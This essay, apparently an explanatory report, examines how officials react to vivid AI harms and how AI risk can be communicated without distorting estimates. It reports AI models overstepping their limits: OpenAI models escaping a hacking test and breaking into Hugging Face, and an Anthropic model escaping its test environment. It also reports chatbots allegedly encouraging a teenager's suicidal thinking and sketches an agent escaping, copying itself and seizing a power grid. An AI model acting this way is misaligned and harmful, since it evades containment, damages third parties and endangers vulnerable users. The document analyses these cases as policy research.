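California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. According to the department, Cruise at first showed officials video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this but later admitted to submitting a false report about the crash to federal regulators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

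The crash rate alone could not have justified the suspension. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver, far too few to tell whether they were more or less deadly than human drivers. At the 2023 national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, one would expect about 0.06 deaths over that distance.

But a single robotaxi crash can reveal more than a single crash by a human driver. Every Cruise car ran the same software, so any of them might have dragged a person in the same circumstances, and the company recalled all 950 to fix the fault. The crash also gave officials reason to doubt Cruise's honesty, and they relied on its reports to judge the safety of its cars.

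California also left the permits of Cruise's competitor Waymo alone. If officials had been reacting mainly to the image of a driverless car dragging a woman, they would probably have become wary of all driverless cars.

Waymo has since built up a much better record. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes were too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large. Deaths are still hard to compare because, at the national rate, one would expect fewer than two in the 127 million miles Waymo had reached by September 2025.

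In October 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a shop cat well known in San Francisco's Mission District. Residents built a shrine, and Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, called for voters in each county to decide whether to allow driverless cars. One cat's death is almost no evidence of the danger to people, so the reaction looks like overweighting. However, the Teamsters union, which represents many drivers, already wanted limits on driverless cars, so the proposal may have owed more to existing opposition than to the cat's death.

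The federal response to Waymo's behaviour around school buses was easier to defend. Regulators opened an investigation that October after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district then reported about 20 similar violations, and Waymo recalled its software in December. No child had been hurt, but the fault kept recurring and could easily have killed one.

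In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Federal regulators opened another investigation but let the cars keep running. An investigation lets officials check the company's account with little disruption, so they can justify one without believing the cars are dangerous. A suspension requires stronger evidence because passengers might switch to human drivers with a worse safety record, much as some travellers switched from planes to cars after the September 2001 attacks.

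### Teenagers' deaths and chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and drawn him away from people who could have helped.

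OpenAI denied responsibility. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case, though a settlement does not establish what caused a death.

Few harms are more vivid, or feel nearer to parents whose children use the same products. On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. Raine's father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee five days later.

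On 13 October, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must regularly remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is a machine. A state senator had introduced the bill in January, before Raine died, so his case did not prompt it, but may have helped it pass. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept minors from using many companion chatbots.

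Nobody knows how many young people have died because of a chatbot. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. This figure measures how many users are in distress, but it doesn't measure how many the chatbot has harmed or helped.

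Counting the suicide victims who used chatbots would not show whether chatbots raise the risk either. Pew found in 2025 that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, and more than 2,000 Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide each year. If chatbots had no effect and users were at the same risk as everyone else, one would still expect over 1,200 of those who died to have used one. Showing that chatbots raise the risk would require comparing users with otherwise similar teenagers who don't use them, or comparing products with different safeguards.

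Without a known rate, the harm could be rare or common. Officials still had reason to respond, because the conversations were evidence of how a product behaved when a child was in danger. Requiring a crisis procedure places little burden on companies and may be worthwhile even if chatbots cause few deaths. A ban for all teenagers would need better evidence, because some may get help from a chatbot that they would not seek elsewhere.

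### From the Hugging Face breach to three proposals in Congress

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the breach was serious but did limited immediate harm. Observers called it the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long worried about.

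News reports could make the intrusion sound even larger. *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reported more than 17,000 cyberattacks. Hugging Face had described tens of thousands of automated actions within one intrusion, so the figure probably counts each action as a separate attack.

There was almost no data on how often such incidents happened. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that Anthropic found three similar incidents when it checked its own records after OpenAI's disclosure, and that Meta revealed another on 6 August. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tests the companies ran and how many escapes they missed. The companies didn't have to report any of these incidents. Laws in California and New York require them to disclose only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

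Federal officials and lawmakers responded quickly at first. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. By then, a Democrat and a Republican in the House had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order companies to shut down dangerous models. Six House members from both parties had also proposed mandatory security audits.

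In a 31 July letter, lawmakers asked OpenAI for a briefing and raised its apparent failure to detect the attack in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). On 3 August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records.

The White House finished a framework for testing new models in early August, but this was not a response to the breach. According to Fortune (2026), it came from an executive order of 2 June that allows the government to review powerful models for up to 30 days before their launch. The administration did not publish the framework at the time. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that the final version had no process for public incident reporting, the very thing the breach had led people to call for. (The European Union already requires the developers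 of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.)

A second round of official responses began in September. On September 10, 51 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were also responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had announced that week that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought AI companies were behaving irresponsibly.

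The dates fit that explanation. Solender (2026) counted several new bipartisan efforts in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Congress is usually in recess in August, so some of these efforts may have been a delayed reaction to the breach. Hawley and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal cited the recent hacks when they asked for a vote on their bill to evaluate AI systems.

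Campaigners used both the hacks and the whistleblowers to make their case. In a 16 September letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that it should now be clear that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits.

None of this led to a vote of the full House before the November elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that nothing would happen before a recess lasting until after Election Day. Congress had also done little on AI in calmer years, so the delay is only weak evidence that members were unmoved.

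President Trump's statements changed direction more than once:

- On 29 July he said, "We're looking at controls", but warned against restrictions that would let China overtake the United States.
- On 13 September he accepted that there could be guardrails. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he also blamed "negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen".
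- On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).
- By 9 November he was saying that AI risks could be managed and was again open to guardrails, as Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported.

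If Trump's fear faded after July, that might explain why he became more dismissive in September, but not why he softened again in November. The September outburst came two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, so Trump may have been responding to that proposal more than to any estimate of the danger. Competition with China came up in July and on both days in September.

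His administration also acted more strictly than some of his statements suggest. In June, before the breach, it had used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its most advanced models from public use. By early December, a White House task force had given the leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

By 4 December, Congress was considering three major proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

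| Proposal | Main rule | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government safety standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest and the only one with backers from both parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

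### Hype or a warning shot

A week after the disclosure, the legal scholar Kate Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Lawfare, 2026) that officials risked learning the wrong lesson. In her view, OpenAI had described its own security failure as proof of how capable its models were. She thinks the company made the best of a crisis shortly before it hoped to sell shares to the public, but not that it staged the breach.

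Klonick calls this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts an industry's most inflated claims about itself. Warnings that a product is dangerously powerful also advertise its power. Legislators who believe the company's story will look for ways to stop a machine they think is nearly uncontrollable, such as a kill switch. But according to Klonick, the breach happened because OpenAI had lowered its models' safeguards for the test and contained the models badly. No outsider was overseeing the test, and it was unclear who was liable for the damage.

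She would instead require incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, security standards for internal testing, and liability for harm to third parties. These rules make sense even to people who don't believe AI will go rogue. She also thinks a bad rule would be hard to reverse, and cites cookie notices on websites as a rule that has outlived its usefulness.

Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, agrees that OpenAI turned a major security failure into publicity, but thinks the implications are real and extend beyond one company. Like a genie, a model can carry out a request in a way its user never wanted. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

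People who call the breach a warning shot think officials should act on it because the harm was small. The same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been far worse. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, asked what we should expect from much more powerful models if developers cannot contain these. This view is stronger because a second company disclosed similar incidents and because, as thezvi reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, OpenAI had received repeated warnings beforehand.

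Poor containment doesn't really answer Hobbhahn's question. If a leading company contained a model poorly this time, it could do so again with a more capable one. Klonick concedes that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, but she objects to what legislators might do in response.

Her warning on that point has proved only partly right. The Kill Switch Act, by her own account, also included incident reporting, and the audit bill appeared at about the same time. By December, the SAFE AI Act included provisions to test models before companies used them internally and to hold developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties. Both are close to what she asked for. But all three proposals also include the power to block dangerous models, which addresses the danger of a machine that is too powerful.

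The idea that warnings serve as advertising also explains some warnings better than others. Amodei cited the breach as a reason to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that slowing down would be worth it. Trump asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. One possible answer is that they believe the danger is real, and they may also expect the rules to hurt their competitors more.

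### How much the breach should change an estimate

Bayes' rule can help to tell overreaction from learning. Suppose that an official put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% before the breach, and that a breach like this was twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not:

- A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19.
- Multiplying by 2 gives odds of 2 to 19.
- Dividing 2 by 21 gives a new probability of about 9.5%.

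The breach would therefore justify nearly doubling the estimate, but an official who now thinks catastrophe more likely than not has overreacted. Leaving the estimate unchanged would also be a mistake.

The same evidence would raise one person's estimate from 20% to 33%, but a sceptic's from 0.1% to only 0.2%. Both could respond sensibly to the breach and still disagree about as much as before.

Choosing the ratio is the hard part, since the 2 in this example is only an assumption. Newport would presumably choose a number close to 1. He sees the breach as a sign that language models are unpredictable, not that a rogue intelligence is at work, and points out that models often didn't follow the suggested approach in this kind of test. If models with lowered safeguards would probably do such things whether or not AI will ever be catastrophic, the breach is weak evidence about catastrophe. Hobbhahn's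 question implies a higher number, because he expects the same problem to get worse as models improve.

The ratio also depends on what the official already knew. Anthropic had disclosed in April that one of its models had escaped from its test environment, and OpenAI had reported shutting down another of its systems the day before it disclosed the breach. An official who had followed these events should have raised their estimate earlier, and so raised it less in July. Further incidents add evidence, but less of it when they come from the same kind of test. Reading about the same breach again should not change the estimate.

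Klonick could reasonably say that the breach hardly changed her view of whether AI will destroy humanity but greatly changed her view of how well OpenAI secures its tests. Similarly, the Cruise crash revealed more about the company's software and honesty than about the average danger of driverless cars.

Officials can thus have good reason to change policy without changing their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Anyone who learned from the breach that companies need not report such incidents had a reason to support a reporting law, even if their estimate of that risk stayed at 5%. We therefore cannot infer from the bills how likely their sponsors think a catastrophe is. Applying the rule to actual officials would require their estimates from before and after the breach, and nobody seems to have collected them.

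### Harms that drew little response

These three cases became prominent partly because officials responded to them, so they can't show how often vivid AI harms produce a response. Estimating that also requires looking for harms that officials largely ignored.

Digital Spirits lists several AI harms from the months before the breach. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages, but the largest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

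Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including some about victims of domestic violence. The attack did far more measurable harm than the breach of Hugging Face, yet drew little reaction from the media or policymakers. Americans may have cared less because the victims were in Mexico. A human also directed the attack, so it looked more like ordinary crime than a machine escaping control.

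Digital Spirits argues that OpenAI's July breach got attention partly because it made a good story and partly because the companies stressed its importance. By contrast, Anthropic's account of its model's escape in April was deep inside a 244-page document. Klonick also thinks that how OpenAI presented the breach shaped the reaction, but she considers this a problem, while Digital Spirits recommends getting better at such presentation. If they are right, how a harm is presented can matter as much as what happened. However, OpenAI's breach was also more serious than Anthropic's incidents, which may partly explain why officials singled it out.

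Harms without a single dramatic event may be even easier to overlook. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and the victims could lose wages and tax refunds. The system was simpler than what people now call AI. The state let it run for nearly two years before stopping the automatic decisions, whereas California acted against Cruise 22 days after one crash.

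Human drivers in the United States kill more than 7,000 pedestrians a year, and few of those deaths lead to anything like the scrutiny Cruise received. The difference is partly reasonable, since officials can get a whole fleet's software fixed but have no similar way to correct every careless driver.

A fairer test would start with a full list of AI incidents, including those that few people noticed. Researchers could ask one group to rate how vivid and near each incident was, and another to rate how much harm it did and how much it revealed. Neither group would be told what officials did next. Researchers could then check which ratings best predicted the officials' response, allowing for whether officials already had the power to act.

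## Methods for communicating AI risk without distorting the estimates

A campaigner may want a message about AI to alarm people, and a government may want it to calm them. Neither result shows whether people ended up with a better idea of the risk. A message avoids distortion if it meets three conditions:

- People's estimates match the information they were given.
- Their estimates change when the stated probability changes.
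- Their estimates do not depend on how gripping the wording is.

People can still be worried after a message that passes this test, and it is reasonable to worry about a 5% chance of catastrophe. They make an error if a harrowing story in the message leads them to put that chance at 15%.

### A worked design

An experiment by Sunstein (2002) is a good model. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. He either just mentioned the cancer or described it as "very gruesome and intensely painful". Each student saw one of the four combinations.

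With the plain wording, the average offer rose from $71 for the smaller risk to $194 for the larger one, an increase of 173%. With the gruesome wording, it rose from $133 to $241, or 81%. The students seem to have paid less attention to probability when the cancer was described vividly, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The later version with Harvard students found a difference in the same direction.

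But the price people offer doesn't measure how likely they think the harm is. A student who offered $100 may have believed the figure of 1 in 1,000,000 and hated the thought of that cancer. A similar study of AI risk should measure probability estimates, worry and willingness to pay separately.

Suppose participants read about an invented city whose hospitals are about to let AI agents run their computer systems. Engineers put the chance that an agent will shut the systems down for a day in the next year at either 1% or 20%. The plain version says that staff switch to paper records, ambulances go elsewhere and some patients die. The vivid version describes the same consequences through one nurse's night shift and adds nothing about how often such failures happen.

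The city is invented so that participants know nothing else about the risk, and their estimates should match the engineers' figure. With a real risk such as AI, someone who had thought about it for years could reasonably keep her own estimate.

The table shows four sets of median estimates that the experiment might produce.

| Plain, 1% stated | Plain, 20% stated | Vivid, 1% stated | Vivid, 20% stated | Interpretation |
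|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 1% | 20% | No distortion |
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 40% | The story raises estimates, but people still respond to the probability |
| 1% | 20% | 15% | 20% | The story makes people much less sensitive to the probability |
| 8% | 12% | 8% | 12% | People did not take in the number, whatever the wording |

If readers of the vivid version estimated the risk accurately but worried as much at 1% as at 20%, the story would not have distorted their estimates. Like the frightened traveller, they would know the probability, but their level of worry would not depend on it.

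The experiment would need many participants, because testing whether a story changes the effect of probability takes about four times as many people as testing for an equally large overall effect of the story. With about 20 students per group, Sunstein had little chance of getting a clear answer.

### Giving small probabilities a context

People often fail to take in a small probability even when the wording is plain. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people how likely a serious accident at a chemical plant was. On average, people would pay about the same insurance premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000,000.

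Each person saw only one of these risks, and each risk sounds small on its own. Seeing several together helps less than one might expect. In a study Sunstein cites on serious injuries, people would pay only 20% more to cut a risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

Kunreuther and colleagues also compared the plant's risk with other risks, such as dying in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context before they can tell low probabilities apart, so a single comparison at the end of a press release is unlikely to be enough.

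Sunstein also cites a 1998 experiment on the effect of giving people more context about a risk. The 1,402 participants, all homeowners, read a news story and imagined finding radiation in their home. In one story, a builder had illegally made the foundations with sand contaminated by nuclear waste. In another, the sand naturally contained uranium. Some homeowners learned only that their cancer risk was 1 in 100,000. Others also received a chart that marked their radiation level with an arrow and showed the level at which the government recommends action, along with the risks of other causes of death.

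The table gives their average rating of the threat, on a scale from 4 to 23.

| Information given | Nuclear waste | Natural uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk only | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| Cancer risk and chart | 10.5 | 7.6 |

The chart lowered the rating by about two points in both cases. Making the nuclear waste risk ten times smaller, without the chart, lowered the rating by only 0.6. The chart also raised concern where it was warranted, increasing the rating from 13.9 to 15.8 among homeowners who imagined a radon level with a 4% risk of lung cancer.

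However, the chart did nothing to close the gap between the two stories, which stayed at 2.8 points. Context can apparently help people see that a small risk is small without stopping the story from affecting them. (The nuclear waste story also gave people reasons to distrust officials, so some of the gap may be more than a reaction to frightening words.)

*Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* recommends comparing a risk with the same risk at a different time or with an official standard, and warns that less suitable comparisons can backfire. An AI company could follow this advice by reporting how often its agents broke out of tests this year and last year. If it instead told people that its product is safer than their car, that would probably sound like an excuse.

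The period a figure covers matters too. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein argue that drivers neglect seat belts because the risk on any one trip is too small to bother them. In a study Sunstein mentions, people were told that their chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, or two a day for 55 years, that 1 in 4 million chance adds up to about 1%.

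If the annual risk of AI catastrophe stays constant at 1%, the risk over 25 years is 22%. Both figures are accurate, and a communicator could choose whichever suits her purpose. Giving both makes it harder to steer people's reactions.

### Frequencies, graphs and labels

Health researchers often recommend frequencies, such as "10 in every 1,000 women", instead of percentages. Their main benefit is that people find them easier to calculate with. In 1995, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems such as working out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer. Participants solved 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% with frequencies.

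But stating a risk as a frequency can also make people picture the victims. In 2000, Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of the clinicians told that patients like him had a 20% chance of becoming violent, 21% refused. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 such patients would become violent, 41% refused.

People can also pay too much attention to the number of cases and too little to the total. LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describes a choice between two urns, one with 1 red marble out of 10 and the other with 8 out of 100. Drawing a red marble wins a prize, yet 30–40% of students choose the second urn, where their chance of winning is 8% instead of 10%. Risk comparisons should therefore use the same total throughout.

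In *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, Heard and Rakow (2022) showed 85 students graphs with identical data, labelled either as the risk of lung cancer from smoking or as the risk of a car crash from speeding. The students rated the cancer risk higher, and their ratings of it rose less between the low-risk and high-risk points on the graph. In a second study with 100 people, this difference between cancer and crashes was larger when the information came as a single written statement than as a graph.

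A graph may therefore help people keep responding to probability when an outcome is dreadful. However, part of the first result could be an artefact, because the cancer ratings started higher and had less room to rise.

The name of a risk can have a similar effect. Heard and Rakow cite a study of how people decide whether to eat beef. Participants considered probability when the text referred to Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, but relied on their emotions when it said "mad cow disease". "Rogue AI" and "loss of control" may differ in the same way, and researchers could easily test this with the hospital experiment.

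### Stating uncertainty

Experts sometimes hide uncertainty because they fear admitting it will make people trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw a figure with a numerical range, for example a fall of 116,000 in unemployment with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Others read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

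The table combines the first four experiments. It gives effects in standard deviations, compared with people who read the figure alone.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

People who saw a range trusted the figure slightly less, as they should, and trusted its source about as much as before. The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% made the headline figure of 3.9% seem a little less certain, but did not detectably reduce trust in the figure or the statisticians. Adding only the word "estimated" had no clear effect on any of these measures.

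AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine." That is a fair summary for official statistics, but the experiments concerned measured facts, whereas estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are forecasts.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) partly closed this gap in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*. In an international experiment on Covid-19 statistics with 10,519 people, giving a numerical range again slightly reduced trust in the figure but not in its source. Their later work found similarly small effects for forecasts. But a forecast of Covid cases starts from a count of past cases, and nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophe.

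The width of the range is a bigger problem. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was did not clearly change. Readers may therefore treat a range of 0.1% to 20% for AI catastrophe much like a range of 3.7% to 4.1% for unemployment. A communicator should explain that the wider range means well-informed people disagree about whether the danger is remote or serious.

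Readers may also give the highest estimate too much weight. Sunstein describes an experiment in which Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting information from government and industry about a risk. The participants treated the more alarming information as more informative, whichever side it came from. People who learn that experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from 0.12% to 20% may therefore lean towards 20%.

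Sunstein concludes that presenting both reassuring and alarming accounts might not help. But for AI, leaving out one side would hide how much experts disagree, which is the most important thing to know about the estimates. It would be better to show how many experts gave each answer than to give only a range, because a range makes one outlier look as important as a hundred people near the middle.

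### When there is no base rate

Several of these methods depend on a measured frequency, so they suit robotaxi crashes better than human extinction.

| Method | Use for AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Frequency, such as 1 in 20 | Misleading if it suggests that someone has counted cases |
| Comparison with car accidents | Misleading unless it says that one figure is measured and the other is a judgement |
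| Comparison of the same risk over time | Useful for test results, such as how often agents escape |
| Relative risk, such as "five times as likely" | Useful if experts agree on the ratio |
| Numerical range | Useful if it says whose estimates it covers |
| Graph of individual estimates | Useful for showing how much experts disagree |

Relative risk deserves more attention here, because it can be meaningful even when people disagree about the absolute risk. Two people could accept the 2026 expert panel's view that rapid AI progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely as slow progress does, even if one thinks the risk rises from 2% to 10% and the other from 0.02% to 0.1%.

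"Five times as likely" sounds alarming whether the starting risk is low or high. Heard and Rakow warn that people often misunderstand relative risks, particularly for rare outcomes. A message that uses one should therefore also say that experts disagree about the starting level.

Researchers can check whether a message conveyed the experts' estimate without distortion by asking readers what the experts estimated and comparing their answers with the text. But without a base rate for AI catastrophe, researchers can't check whether the experts were right, so readers can understand the message correctly and still come away with a wrong estimate.

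### Fear and advice

A *fear appeal* tries to change people's behaviour by describing a threat. A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues covered 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. They worked better when the message told people what they could do, and when people had to do it only once. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

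An earlier meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) was less encouraging. It included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and how able people felt to deal with it. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond effectively. Few experiments met these conditions, but the result matters because stated intentions are easier to change than behaviour.

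People who feel frightened and helpless may deal with the fear by dismissing the danger or avoiding the subject. Psychologists call this *defensive avoidance*, and it might explain why the visitors who saw the most frightening film about lung cancer were less willing to have an X-ray.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect the same reaction to messages about extinction, based on *terror management theory*, which holds that people reminded of death cling harder to their existing view of the world. On this account, the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" attracts attention, but most people then dismiss it. The evidence for the theory is weaker than they suggest, since Many Labs 4, a replication project in 21 laboratories, failed to reproduce one of its central findings.

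Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that such warnings did move the people who now work on AI safety, but they think these people are unusual. Another possibility is that these people could see something useful to do about the danger, such as research.

Most people have no obvious way to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe. A homeowner who finds radon can install a fan, but a voter who fears AI can do little more than write to a politician or support a campaign. Telling voters that one letter will make humanity safe would distort their estimate of how much the action helps. Fear appeals are easier to justify for smaller harms that people can do something about, such as when a parent can change a chatbot's settings or a hospital can keep backup paper records.

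Even a successful fear appeal can distort estimates. These meta-analyses count a message as effective if it moves people in the intended direction, whether or not their idea of the risk is accurate. A campaign could count as effective even if it made everyone think a rare harm was ten times as common as it is. Researchers could easily check for this by also asking people how likely they think the harm is.

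### Cost-benefit analysis as a check on fear

Officials can also keep fear from distorting their own decisions, whatever the public thinks. Sunstein wants institutions to give genuine risks more attention than tiny ones, and he has long argued that cost-benefit analysis can help. An official who has to write down the probability of a harm can't overlook that probability, however horrible the harm is.

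American courts have sometimes required regulators to show that a risk is large enough to justify a rule. In 1980 the Supreme Court required the workplace safety agency to show a significant risk before regulating a toxic substance. In 1991 an appeals court struck down an environmental regulation because its costs were out of proportion to its benefits.

Suppose that a safety rule for AI would cost $20 billion and cut the probability of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth:

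- If the probability is 20%, the rule cuts it to 18% and prevents $200 billion in expected damage.
- If the probability is 0.1%, the rule cuts it to 0.09% and prevents $1 billion.
- The rule pays for itself if the probability is above 2%.

The analysis can't determine which probability is right, but it means officials only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below 2%, which is a more useful question to argue about than the exact figure.

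The method is less helpful for extinction because the result depends on the value the analyst puts on the loss. If the disaster would cost $10,000 trillion, the rule pays for itself at any probability above 0.002%. An analyst who sets the value high enough can justify almost any precaution, which is close to the worst-case fixation the method was supposed to prevent.

The argument from bias also supports only part of the method. It gives officials a good reason to list all the consequences and their probabilities, including the losses from delaying useful technology. But it doesn't show that they should convert every consequence into dollars and choose the option with the best total, because people can judge the size of a risk correctly and still object to others imposing it on them.

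### Structured expert judgement

The probabilities in a cost-benefit analysis of AI catastrophe have to come from experts. If officials simply invite experts to a meeting, the most vivid speaker may have the most influence. *Structured expert judgement* is meant to prevent this by having each expert answer the same questions privately and give reasons. In Roger Cooke's version, the experts also answer questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight.

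For AI, the extra questions could be about how models will perform in the next six months. But as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies, a good record on such questions does not show that a forecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction is accurate. The method is more promising for parts of the problem that people can observe, such as how often a company would detect an escaped agent.

It can also expose inconsistencies like the one in the 2023 survey, where a catastrophe caused by loss of control seemed more likely than a catastrophe caused by AI in general. Organisers could put both questions to the same experts, point out any conflict and ask for revised answers.

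### Scenarios that seem too likely

In a scenario exercise, officials act out their response to an invented crisis. The exercise can reveal practical problems, for example that nobody in the room has the legal power to shut down a model. It is also designed to make the crisis vivid, so participants may leave thinking the crisis is more likely than they did before.

Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 how detail can raise an estimate. They asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The second event is an instance of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the average estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake and flood and 2.2% for a flood from any cause.

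An AI scenario can easily produce the same error. A story might have an AI agent escape from a test, copy itself to other computers, steal money, hire people to help it and take over a power grid. If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of happening once the previous steps have occurred, the whole story has a probability of about 17%. Participants may remember that each step was likely and think the ending is likely too.

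They can also make the opposite mistake by treating the steps as independent. *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* gives the example of a nuclear plant where a faulty valve goes unnoticed, an emergency requires that valve, and the backup is out of service for maintenance. If each had a 1 in 100 chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in a million. But a badly run plant may be more prone to all three, which would make the combination much more likely.

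A scenario can be unlikely without its outcome being unlikely, because an agent could take over a power grid in many other ways. Organisers of scenario exercises should therefore ask participants to estimate the chance of the general outcome before and after the exercise. A higher estimate afterwards may be reasonable if the exercise revealed that nobody could shut down the model, but it is a distortion if the exercise only made the takeover easier to picture. Running several scenarios, including a false alarm, would make it harder for a single story to dominate participants' estimates.

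### Whether vivid warnings are fair

People who favour vivid warnings argue that plain ones leave the public too calm. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* argues that the availability heuristic can counteract complacency, since people are much more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases where things went wrong. Sunstein advises a government that wants to raise concern about a genuine danger to draw attention to the worst case instead of the statistics.

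To calm people down, he suggests that a government may do better to change the subject, because talking about a tiny risk can increase concern even if most of the talk is reassuring. After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush encouraged Americans to fly by presenting it as patriotic rather than by telling them how unlikely another attack was.

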